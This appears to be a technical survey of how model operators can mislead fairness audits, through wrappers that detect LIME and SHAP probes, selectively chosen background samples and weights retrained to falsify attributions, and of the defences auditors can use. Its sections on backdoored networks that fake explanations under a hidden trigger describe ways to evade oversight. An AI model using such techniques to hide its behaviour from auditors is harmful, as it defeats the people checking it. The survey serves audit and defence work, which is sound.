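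The range for LIME is too narrow to rely on. Over ten repetitions, the figures for unwrapped COMPAS and wrapped Communities and Crime each had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the gap between the two figures. If the results are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.115 would falsely flag the unwrapped COMPAS model in roughly three of every ten audits and miss the wrapped Communities and Crime model about as often. An auditor who has the choice should run this test with SHAP.

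The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because each tool was tested on only three unwrapped models. A test that wrongly flagged half of all honest operators would still produce no false alarms in three trials one time in eight. All three models were also one-line rules based on a single feature. A real credit model has a more complicated boundary between approval and refusal, so its answers for nearby inputs may differ more often.

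To set CAD-Detect's threshold for a particular model, the auditor can train several models of her own to imitate the operator's answers on real records. She runs CAD-Detect on each and chooses a threshold above the differences she finds. Her imitations have no wrapper, so any difference CAD-Detect finds in them comes from the data and the tool.

The number of features also seems to matter. The distance between wrapped and unwrapped results shrinks down the table, from 0.19 to 0.03 for LIME and from at least 0.22 to about 0.12 for SHAP. Three datasets that also differ in size and subject can't prove that the number of features is responsible, but there is good reason to expect it. With 100 features, even the nearest records differ from a case in many ways, so their answers are a weaker guide to what its answer should be.

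### Removing the suspect answers

CAD-Defend tries to recover the true explanation. When LIME or SHAP makes its copies of a case, the auditor scores the model's answer to each copy and discards the copies that score below a cutoff. The tool makes more copies until the usual number remain, then computes the attribution from them. The cutoff can be a low percentile of the scores for real records, though Carmichael and Scheirer used a fixed 0.75 in their experiments.

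They compared the ranking of features in each explanation with the features the model really used. On COMPAS, LIME's agreement was 0.31 without a wrapper and fell to 0.23 or 0.10 with one. CAD-Defend brought it back to 0.30 and 0.31. It worked less well for one of the wrapped Communities and Crime models, where race rose only to second place in LIME's ranking, though CAD-Detect still flagged that model.

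The filter can harm an undoctored explanation. On the unwrapped Communities and Crime model, it reduced LIME's agreement from 0.21 to 0.16, although it improved SHAP's. An auditor is therefore safer running CAD-Detect first and filtering only if it raises an alarm.

### What the defence requires

The auditor needs no weights, gradients or training data, and she doesn't have to know what type of model the operator uses. She does need the following:

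- **Queries.** Yes-or-no answers are enough. On COMPAS, the results became steady above about 1,000 altered copies, a small fraction of the millions that the tools generate when they explain every test case.
- **Real records she can trust.** She should collect them herself, because an operator who supplies them can pick convenient ones. The same problem arises with SHAP's background data.
- **Knowledge of how the tool alters inputs.** She has this if she runs the tool herself.
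- **Normal treatment of real records.** The test looks for a difference between answers to real and artificial inputs. If the operator recognises the auditor's account and sends everything from it to the harmless model, there is no difference to find.

Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that real records can be expensive or difficult to collect. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD was almost as accurate with 10% of the data as with all of it. But COMPAS has only seven features, so a small sample covers most kinds of defendant. A lender's records have more features, and a small sample may contain nobody who resembles an unusual applicant.

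They also assume that the operator doesn't know when the audit happens. A burst of near-identical applications would reveal the audit, so they recommend mixing copies of different cases and limiting the rate of queries. They did not test a wrapper that acts only some of the time. Because CAD-Detect works with averages, such a wrapper would produce a smaller difference, but it would also hide less of the bias from LIME and SHAP.

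An operator who knows about KNN-CAD could try to make the harmless model's answers fit those of nearby real cases. That would largely defeat the wrapper's purpose, because if artificial applicants get the same biased answers as similar real ones, the explanation tool can detect the bias. The argument is weaker for artificial applicants far from any real record, because their neighbours are a poor guide to the normal answer. Carmichael and Scheirer did not run this experiment.

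### Making the test inputs more realistic

Another remedy is to send inputs that the wrapper cannot distinguish from real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with data generators, programs that learn which values occur together in real records and then create plausible new records. The best of their three generators used a collection of random decision trees.

They also tested IME, an older tool that estimates the same quantities as SHAP. IME takes replacement values from real records. It is slower because it handles one feature at a time instead of fitting a linear formula. The biased model used only the sensitive feature, and they measured how often each tool ranked that feature first. They also simulated an operator who knew which generator the auditor would use and had trained the wrapper to recognise that generator's output.

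| Tool and dataset | Standard sampling, operator expects it | Tree-based sampling, operator expects standard | Tree-based sampling, operator expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |
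| IME, COMPAS | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| IME, German Credit | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| IME, Communities and Crime | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Realistic sampling made LIME reliable on the two smaller sets of features, even against an informed operator. SHAP improved only when the operator did not expect realistic sampling. SHAP still combines some of the applicant's values with generated ones, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the combination can look artificial even if each part is realistic.

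The 20% for SHAP on COMPAS understates how useful the explanations are to an auditor. To recognise realistic test inputs, the wrapper had to treat many real defendants as tests too, so it used the biased model for only 43% of them, compared with 80% when it was designed for standard sampling. Race therefore had not decided the outcome in more than half the cases. An auditor also doesn't need every explanation to be right, because if 20% put race first, the chance that none of 20 would do so is about 1%.

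None of the combinations in the table worked well on Communities and Crime. Tree-based sampling succeeded there with SHAP and IME when the operator had prepared for a different generator. SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in 94% of cases against a wrapper trained on one of the other two generators, and IME did so in 86% against a wrapper trained on the other. LIME with tree-based sampling failed against every wrapper. Many of the dataset's 100 features are shares of a population that must add up to a whole, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe that the generators miss these strict relationships, while the wrapper learns to detect inputs that violate them.

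Before sending any test inputs, the auditor can check how easily they can be told apart from real records. She mixes the two and trains a classifier to separate them. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that a wrapper would also have difficulty, while a high one means that the inputs are too artificial to use. The operator may have far more real records to train on, so a wrapper might still detect the test inputs even if her classifier can't.

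An auditor needs more than query access for realistic sampling if the generator learns from the operator's training data, as it did in these experiments. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors that data for sensitive models. The generator could instead learn from a representative sample from another source, but it would reproduce any gaps in that sample.

Several other methods follow the same idea. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) introduces Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference records close to the case. Averaged over ten runs, scaffolding affected it less than it affected ordinary SHAP. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a version of LIME that draws its copies from a generative neural network. It also describes an approach that builds a measure of each copy's similarity to real data into the explanation.

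### Multiplying the two tools' scores

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP because the two tools fail in different ways. LIME resists a wrapper that is mediocre at recognising tests but fails abruptly once the wrapper becomes good at it, while SHAP starts to degrade earlier but more gradually. SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the only dataset in the experiment, it identified race in more than 80% of cases until the wrapper's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, reached about 0.75. After that, its identification rate declined more slowly than LIME's.

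Chauhan and colleagues say that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tested SHLIME only against wrappers designed for LIME or for SHAP. An operator who expected an auditor to use SHLIME would design a wrapper for both. Since a wrapper for LIME leaves SHAP unaffected, some of SHLIME's apparent strength may come from the choice of wrappers.

Multiplying a feature's LIME and SHAP scores can also hide a feature that the model relies on. In an example from Slack and colleagues, scaffolding changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0, which would make the product zero even if the SHAP score were large. The product also loses the direction of the effect, because two negative scores give a positive product. An auditor learns more by keeping the two scores separate and investigating any feature with a large score from one method and a score near zero from the other. Honest models also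 produce such disagreements, so they are only a reason to test further.

### Scoring an explanation using only real records

Sometimes the auditor already has an explanation, or several that conflict, and wants to know what to believe. Two common measures of an explanation's quality, PGI and PGU, are calculated by altering the inputs and recording how much the output changes. PGI alters the features that the explanation marks as important, and a larger change in the output gives a better score. PGU alters the features marked as unimportant, and a smaller change gives a better score. Both use artificial inputs, so a wrapper can fool them in the same way it fools LIME and SHAP.

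Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, proposed AXE, which uses only real records and the model's answers to them. For each case, the auditor takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the real records most similar on those features alone. She uses the model's answers for those records to predict its answer for the case. The AXE score is the share of cases she predicts correctly. If a model decides by race, records that match on race will have the same answer, so an explanation that ranks race highest scores close to 1.

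*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the three measures could distinguish true explanations from manipulated ones for ten scaffolded models. The models came from the same three datasets. Half had wrappers built to fool LIME, and half had wrappers built to fool SHAP. For each model, Rawal and colleagues wrote correct explanations, which named the protected feature, and manipulated ones, which named an irrelevant feature the wrapper was meant to promote. A measure passed only if it gave the correct explanation the best score.

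PGU failed for seven of the ten models and PGI for three, while AXE never failed. AXE's narrowest margin was on Communities and Crime, where the correct explanation scored 0.955 and a manipulated one scored 0.760. The 100 features that weakened the other defences did AXE little harm because it compared records on only one feature at a time.

These conditions favoured AXE because every model depended on a single feature and the false explanations named features unrelated to it. AXE is worse at detecting false explanations that name a related feature, because it gives high scores to any feature that predicts the model's answers, whether or not the model uses it. If a bank's model uses ethnicity and its explanation names postcode instead, the explanation may score almost as well as a true one.

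### When changing one feature is enough

Many audits don't need an attribution for every feature at once. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some models behave. The proof covers any method whose attributions add up to the change in output and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. It assumes only a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks. They conclude that, for a concrete question, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method.

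To check whether ethnicity changes decisions, the auditor can change only the ethnicity in real applications and look for an incoherent pair. Everything else stays real, so the altered applications are harder to recognise as tests than LIME's copies. In the COMPAS experiment, a single defendant would be enough to expose the model if the wrapper treated both versions as real. Even if the wrapper sent one version to the harmless model, a change in the answer would prove that race affected the outcome, because nothing else differed. The test usually takes far fewer queries than a single SHAP explanation.

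Some features cannot change alone without making the record impossible. If the auditor raises the white share of a community's population and leaves the other shares as they are, the total exceeds 100%, which a wrapper can detect. She can adjust the other shares to match, but then she cannot tell which feature caused a change in the answer. She can also compare pairs of real communities that differ in racial composition but are alike in most other respects. A wrapper that looks for artificial inputs would not find any in these records, but the remaining differences between the communities might explain a different answer.

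The direct test also works on a stated reason. If a refusal letter gives missed payments as the reason, the auditor can remove them from real refused applications and count how many decisions change. A low count doesn't prove that the reason is false, because another factor may be enough for refusal on its own. If she has no feature in mind, she can use SHAP with CAD-Detect to choose which ones to examine, then test each one by changing it in real records.

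## Reference data chosen to mislead

SHAP explains a case by comparing it with background data, which the auditor often has to get from the operator. The operator can change the attributions by choosing which records to hand over, without altering the model or SHAP itself.

### How the background changes the answer

Suppose a model adds one point to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $40,000. If the people in the background data earn $30,000 on average, SHAP attributes +10 points to her income. If they earn $60,000 on average, it attributes −20. Both attributions are correct, but they compare her income with different averages.

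No single background suits every purpose, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing one to fit the comparison the explanation is meant to make. A refused loan applicant might want to know how she differs from the average applicant, or from similar people who got the loan. Sometimes there is no obvious set of records to use. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) point out in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* that a rule-based decision system may have no training data.

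Even with an agreed source of background records, the random draw of those records can change a SHAP explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP several times on the same model and the same applicants, with 100 background records each time. For one refused German Credit applicant, the top three features in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second run they were savings, checking account status and credit history. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, pairs of runs on one neural network had different top features 43% of the time. An operator that dislikes the leading reason for a refusal may therefore be able to replace it just by running SHAP again.

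Agreement between runs does not prove the answer is right either. Summarising the background as a few typical records made runs much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the resulting top three differed substantially from the full background's in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

### Moving the blame for a gap between groups

An auditor may want to explain why a model scores one group lower than another. She can average SHAP's attributions over all pairs of one person from the group she is explaining, *F*, and one from the background group, *B*. The averaged attributions Φ then add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs:

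$$\sum_i \Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[f(z)]$$

This fixes the total but not how it divides among the features. Suppose a bank's model starts everyone at 40 points, adds 20 for a high income and 20 for a long credit history, and takes 20 from women with a short history. To keep the sums small, suppose that all the women have a low income and a short history, so they score 20. The men are of two types, and both types score 60:

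- **High income, short history.** A woman differs from this man in sex and income. Each accounts for 20 points of the 40-point gap, whichever switches first.
- **Low income, long history.** A woman differs from this man in sex and history. If sex switches first, it changes nothing, because the penalty applies only to short histories. If it switches second, it costs 20 points. Sex therefore averages −10, and history gets the other −30.

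Eight of every ten men at this bank are of the first type. The bank could instead give the auditor a sample in which eight of ten are of the second type:

| Background | Men's average score | Sex | Income | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative men | 60 | −18 | −16 | −6 | −40 |
| Men the bank picked | 60 | −12 | −4 | −24 | −40 |

Sex was the largest factor and is now half as large as credit history. Every record is real, and SHAP has made no mistake.

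The trick works only because the effect of sex depends on another feature. If the model subtracted 20 points from every woman's score, sex would get −20 whichever men the bank picked as the reference data. Complex models often contain such dependencies, so an auditor can't assume that the trick would fail.

### An audit in which the operator supplies the sample

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) study such an audit in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. The auditor first obtains the model's output for every record and each person's group, and finds a gap between groups. The operator replies that the model does not use the sensitive feature directly and that acceptable features explain the gap. This could be true. A model that hires people to carry heavy objects may favour men because they have more muscle on average, even if it ignores sex.

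To check, the auditor needs attributions. She can query the model on any input, but for privacy reasons the operator gives her only a sample of each group's records. A small sample looks normal because some of SHAP's standard tools randomly select 100 records from any larger background dataset. The operator samples one group honestly but favours certain records when sampling the background group. If the auditor reruns SHAP on these samples, she gets the same misleading attributions.

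Laberge and colleagues tried choosing misleading reference data 46 times on four datasets, with 200 records from each group. They accepted only samples that the auditor's test would flag less often than a set limit (10% in the example they show). The sensitive feature's attribution typically fell by about 90% on COMPAS and the Portuguese bank marketing data, and by about half on Adult and on Communities and Crime. In one Adult model, gender went from having the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative.

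Two cruder methods did worse. Taking the best of many random samples had less effect, because an average over a whole group varies little between random samples. Altering the records was riskier, and the auditor's test soon detected it on the two datasets with the most features. Hiding several related features at once seems harder than hiding one. In early trials on Adult that targeted gender, marital status and relationship together, two of the attributions fell considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

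### Testing the sample against all the outputs

The auditor has the outputs for all the records, so she can check whether the sample's outputs look like a random selection from them. Laberge and colleagues give her this test, where *M* is the number of records in each sample and α is the rate of false accusations she will accept:

1. Run the model on the operator's sample from one group and collect the outputs.
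2. Draw *M* outputs at random from the full list for that group.
3. Compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every possible value *t*, take the share of outputs at or below *t* in each set. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

$$KS=\max_t\left|\hat F_{\text{operator}}(t)-\hat F_{\text{random}}(t)\right|$$

4. Apply a Wald test to the average. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the full list, compute

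$$W=\frac{\text{sample mean}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

5. Do the same for the other group.
6. Flag the operator if any of the four p-values is below α/4. A p-value is the chance that an honest random sample would give a result at least this extreme.

The KS test responds to differences anywhere in the range of outputs, and the Wald test to a shift in the average. The division by four is the Bonferroni correction for running four tests. If each test used the full 5%, the auditor could accuse up to 20% of honest operators. With the correction, each test uses 1.25%, so the auditor would accuse at most 5% of them.

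With 200 records and α at 5%, the Wald test raises an alarm when *W* is above about 2.5 or below −2.5. If the full list has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.25, any sample with a mean between about 0.56 and 0.64 passes the Wald test. The KS test raises an alarm at a difference of about 0.16. The auditor could lower that threshold to about 0.11 by comparing the sample directly with the full list, which avoids the noise from the random draw in step 2.

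Laberge and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 honest samples for each model, and it flagged between 3.8% and 5.0% of them, as intended. Honest operators are therefore reasonably safe from false alarms, but the test consistently failed to detect the biased samples.

### Why matching outputs are not enough

In the loan example, every man in both backgrounds scores 60, so no test on outputs can detect the bank's choice of men, however large the sample. That choice can still change the explanation, because men with the same score can have very different features, and SHAP combines their features with the women's. An auditor who knew that only 20% of the bank's male applicants have long histories could detect the choice immediately by looking at the features, because 80% of the men in the sample have long histories.

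Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) had already tested an auditor with this kind of knowledge in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*. In their scenario, the operator publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence that it treats two groups equally. The auditor has independent records from the same population, but not the decisions the model would make about those people.

Having her own records did not help the auditor much. In a simulated loan scheme with a parity gap of 0.2, the operator could publish 200 cases with a gap below 0.1. The auditor compared the incomes in that sample with those in 200 of her own records, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level. When the operator chose the sample well, she flagged it only about 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest samples. She did no better even though she knew that income was the only feature that mattered besides group.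 She was given this advantage because tests that compare many features at once had proved too weak.

The result was similar on real data. The operator published 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records, and the auditor held 1,278 others. The published sample had a much smaller parity gap, but it was no further from the auditor's records than a random sample would have been.

An auditor can miss a biased sample when the bias is in something they cannot compare. Fukuchi and colleagues' auditor had the features but not the decisions, and Laberge and colleagues' auditor had the outputs but lacked most of the features.

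### Testing against the complete data

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a supervisory authority that has the operator's full dataset, with every person's features, group and decision. The authority checks whether the sample the operator gave its auditor is representative. The operator wants to raise the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher, to the usual threshold of 0.8.

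The authority uses four measures of how far the sample is from the full data:

- **KL divergence** compares how common each kind of record is in the two. It becomes infinite if the sample contains a record that does not exist in the full data.
- **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.
- **The KS statistic** compares the decisions.
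- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares how similar the records are to one another within and between the two datasets.

It applies KL, Wasserstein and MMD once to group and decision alone and once with all the features included. These six tests bring the total to seven. For the six, it sets the threshold by drawing many honest samples of the same size and measuring their distances from the full data. A sample that fails any of the seven tests counts as manipulated.

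KL divergence was particularly good at detecting altered records. On three of the seven datasets, it detected every sample from the methods that changed people's features, groups or decisions rather than copying whole real records. Some of those methods kept the Wasserstein distance small, so the authority benefits from using both measures. Removing the MMD tests made almost no difference.

Samples consisting of real records were harder to detect. The table gives the highest ratio that any method reached while passing all seven tests. The full Adult dataset had 5,000 records, and each of the others had 20,000.

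| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger samples leave less room for manipulation because they vary less by chance. Doubling the sample size reduces this variation by about 30%. Even with 20% samples, the operator could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these started close to 0.8. In the third, bank account fraud, only about 1% of cases have the outcome used to calculate the ratio. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 such cases, so exchanging a few of them changes the ratio a lot.

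Access to the full data made it much easier to detect samples drawn with Fukuchi and colleagues' method. Lafargue and colleagues used the method to draw 10,000 samples from the Adult data, and only five passed all seven tests, all of them 10% samples. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, which is designed to produce full equality and can't be set to make a smaller improvement that would be harder to detect.

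The seven tests are also too strict for a fair audit. Each uses a 5% significance level with no correction for multiple testing, so together they could flag up to 35% of honest samples, though the true figure is probably lower because the tests overlap. Dividing the level by seven, as Laberge and colleagues' method would, limits the rate to at most 5% but lets more manipulated samples through. An operator that knows the tests can also run them privately and submit only a sample that passes.

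### Who should choose the records

It is safer to take the choice away from the operator than to test the sample afterwards. The auditor can do this in three ways, which require different access:

| Remedy | What the auditor needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She draws the sample | Queries, a numbered list of all records, and the records she picks | The operator falsifies records or answers, or leaves people off the list |
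| She sees all the records | Queries and records access to the full dataset | The operator removes or alters records beforehand |
| She collects independent data | Queries and her own source of records with every feature the model uses | Her records describe a different population |

The auditor needs the least new access if she draws the sample herself. In Laberge and colleagues' audit, she already has a list of outputs for every record, so she can pick entries at random and ask the operator for the corresponding records. The operator reveals no more personal data than before. She should then run each record through the model and check that the output matches the list. This detects many false records, but it misses any that the operator edited without changing the output.

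The operator may also falsify the model's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that an operator can pass a fairness audit this way even on a balanced set of cases. The proposed check is to include some queries whose answers the auditor can verify. If the operator falsifies 5% of its answers and cannot tell which ones she can check, 20 such queries give her about a 64% chance of catching at least one false answer, and 60 give her about a 95% chance.

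Hwang and colleagues' results show that even a random draw can be unrepresentative. The auditor should repeat the analysis with several draws and report how much the attributions vary.

An auditor who sees all the records can compare features and decisions together, as the authority does in Lafargue and colleagues' study. She would usually still draw a sample for SHAP to save computing time. One run by Hwang and colleagues, which explained 9,000 cases with 100 background records, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. The main objection to giving her all the records is privacy, because the operator has to disclose everyone's data.

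An auditor who uses independent data does not have to rely on the operator for records, and she can reuse any real records she has collected for CAD-Detect. But if her population differs from the operator's, SHAP will give different attributions even when both sides are honest, so a mismatch does not prove that the operator chose its sample dishonestly. Her results are still evidence about how the model treats the people in her data. If her records include the decisions people actually received, they can also help her check that the operator gave her the right model.

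The auditor's best starting point is to draw the sample herself, which removes the operator's choice with little loss of privacy. She can also change one feature at a time, which needs no background data. In the loan example, changing only the sex on each woman's application raises her score from 20 to 40, whichever men the bank has picked as reference data.

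## Weights trained to give false attributions

Suppose the bank gives the auditor the model with all its weights. She can check whether a wrapper surrounds it, run it in private as often as she likes, and compute exact gradients instead of estimating attributions from random samples. But the bank may still have trained the weights to produce false attributions.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that two models can give the same output for every realistic case and still have almost completely different attributions.

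### Why the outputs do not determine the gradients

A model's gradient describes how its output would respond to a small change in the input in any direction, including directions in which real cases never vary. For example, if everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, no two people have different incomes and the same tax bill, so the model's decisions about real people don't determine how it would respond if income rose and tax stayed the same.

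The theorem assumes that realistic cases occupy only *d* of the *D* dimensions that the inputs could fill. Photographs fit this well, because most combinations of pixels look like noise, and realistic pictures differ from one another in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Take any model and any target attributions *h\**, scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Another model then exists that gives exactly the same output on every realistic case *x*, and whose gradient attributions *h̃* satisfy

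$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_i(x)-h^*_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

The outputs fix the gradient in *d* directions, and the squared error in each of those is at most 1. In all other directions, the second model can match the target exactly. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues found that 30 directions were enough to describe the variation around each picture, which would limit the mean squared error to 30/784, or about 0.04.

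The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training can find it. Its guarantee is also weak when the features vary freely, because *d* is then close to *D*. The theorem covers attributions, not behaviour. The two models agree on every realistic case, so any test that uses only their outputs on those cases gives the same result for both.

### A loan model that seems to ignore gender

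Anders and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to run from 0 to 1). The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, and a sigmoid function turns the weighted sum into a probability. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, it approves every man and refuses every woman, because even the highest income adds only 0.1.

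Anyone who reads those weights can see the discrimination. The bank therefore adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights go from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

Both models give a woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 a score of −0.85, but her attributions are very different. Each attribution in the table is the feature's weight multiplied by her value for that feature. For these models, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result.

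| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of the total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 95% |
| Doctored weights | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.2% |

LIME and SHAP would be just as misleading here, even if the bank used no wrapper, because both change income without changing taxes to match.

Gender has the same attribution in both rows. It looks negligible in the second only because the attributions for income and taxes, which almost cancel out, are so large. Anders and colleagues rescaled the attributions so that their absolute values added up to 1, which makes gender almost disappear. An auditor who keeps the original units and adds the attributions of features that always move together gets 0.05 for income and taxes combined, against −0.9 for gender.

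She can also remove the part of the weights that has no effect on real applicants. That part lies along *n* = (0, 0.4, −1), and subtracting it from the weights *w* gives

$$w-\frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n$$

Here *n*·*n* is 1.16, and *w*·*n* is 0.04 for the original weights and 1,160.04 for the doctored ones. Both models end up with about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender makes up 88% of the total.

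The simplest check is to change gender from −1 to 1 in an otherwise unchanged application. The score before the sigmoid rises by 1.8 in both models. For the woman above, the probability goes from 30% to 72%, and the refusal becomes an approval. The auditor doesn't need the weights for this check. The altered application is also realistic, because a man and a woman can have the same income and the same tax bill.

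If the form also asked for a title, Mr or Ms, that always matched gender, the bank could move the whole weight of 0.9 from gender to title. Changing only the gender would then have no effect, so the auditor would have to change both. Removing the unrealistic direction would still work, but it would split the weight into 0.45 for each feature, so she should add the two before judging how much gender matters.

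The deception also depends on how exactly the features are related. If some tax bills differed from the 40% rule by 0.01 on this scale, the doctored score would shift by 10 for those people, enough to reverse their decisions. To keep such shifts to 0.1 or less, the bank could add at most 10 times the extra quantity, and gender would then make up 6% of the total weight instead of 0.06%. An auditor can look for such doctoring by listing the features that almost perfectly predict one another and checking whether they have large weights with opposite effects. Honest models can also have such weights, because training does not determine how weight is divided between redundant features, so the pattern is a reason to test further.

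### Image classifiers that always point to the same pixels

In a network with curved data there is no simple quantity to add, so Anders and colleagues tested whether retraining could produce the same effect. They used three standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). They retrained each classifier to keep its outputs while its attribution maps, which mark the important pixels, formed the number 42 for every image.

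The maps matched the target with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, including on test pictures not used in the retraining. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the digits and clothing, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR10. The class probabilities on CIFAR10 typically moved by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the retrained network matched the original less closely than in the theorem. That difference would help an auditor who had both networks, but an auditor would normally see only the retrained one.

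One retrained network produced false attributions under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Agreement among methods that all rely on the gradient is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is true. Adding a method that works on a different principle may help, but an operator can prepare for that too. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, falsified explanations from three classes of method, adapting the training to each.

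### Keeping only the realistic directions

Anders and colleagues' defence does for any network what the subtraction did for the loan model. They call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. For the clothing pictures, it works as follows:

1. Find the real pictures most similar to the one in question. They used 200.
2. Fit a flat surface through the picture and its neighbours, with just enough dimensions to reconstruct the picture well. They used 30.
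3. Compute the ordinary attribution *h*.
4. Keep only the part of *h* that lies along the surface.

If *q*₁ to *q_d* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface, the projected attribution is

$$\hat h=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(q_i\cdot h)\,q_i$$

In CIFAR10, even a picture's nearest neighbours looked too different from it to show which directions of change were realistic, so Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each class of picture. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The realistic directions are those in which the rebuilt picture changes most when the compressed version changes slightly. Estimating these directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Anders and colleagues describe the same task as computationally demanding and difficult for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

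After projection, the maps from the original and retrained networks looked very similar, which suggests that most of the manipulation lay in unrealistic directions. Anders and colleagues also retrained networks to falsify the projected maps directly. These maps changed much less than ordinary ones, even when the retraining put more than twice as much emphasis on the false target. However, they ran these tests on small pictures, and the protection depends on how accurately the auditor estimates the realistic directions.

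For this defence, the auditor needs the weights and also enough real cases to find close neighbours or train an autoencoder. If the operator chooses those cases, it can influence which directions look realistic, much as it can influence SHAP through the background data. For a lender with a few dozen features, the defence would take little computation, and getting trustworthy records would be harder.

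### Other attacks and the defences tested against them

Heo and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that retraining could change a network's explanations with only a slight loss of accuracy, and Anders and colleagues name that work as their main inspiration. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues left the network unchanged and altered its explanation through tiny changes to the input. Noppel and colleagues combined false explanations with backdoors. Their networks produced normal explanations unless an input contained a hidden trigger. In one experiment, the trigger made an Android malware detector classify a malicious app as harmless, and the explanation attributed that result to harmless features.

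Explanations of individual parts of a network can be doctored too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) manipulated feature visualisations, the images that most strongly activate a unit, which researchers use to guess its role. Circuits, small subnetworks that account for a unit's behaviour, were robust to that manipulation but not to a second one aimed at them.

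*Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) found that the backdoor defences in common use at the time failed against backdoors aimed at explanations. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) reports more success with a defence that normalises a network's features after each convolution layer, the type of layer that detects local patterns in images. This defence needs no retraining, so an auditor with the weights could try it on her own copy.

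In 2025 and 2026, Rawal and colleagues tested their AXE score on tabular models against scaffolding but not against retrained weights. The score should work in the loan example, where real records that match on gender predict every decision correctly, but it is less reliable when several features are closely related. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2027; released in August 2026) reports tests on four tabular datasets in which attributions computed with full access to the weights missed a dependence the researchers had planted.

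### Using the weights to run experiments

An auditor with white-box access can compute attributions from the weights, but she can also run experiments, changing something and observing whether the output changes. A feature that training has hidden from the gradient can still affect decisions, and if it does, changing it in the right records will change the output.

An auditor with black-box access can test an input feature by changing it, but the test is more reliable if she holds the weights, because the operator cannot then limit her queries, recognise them as an audit or switch models between them. She can test every feature in thousands of real records, then combinations of features. She can also use gradients to choose where to look, without treating them as proof.

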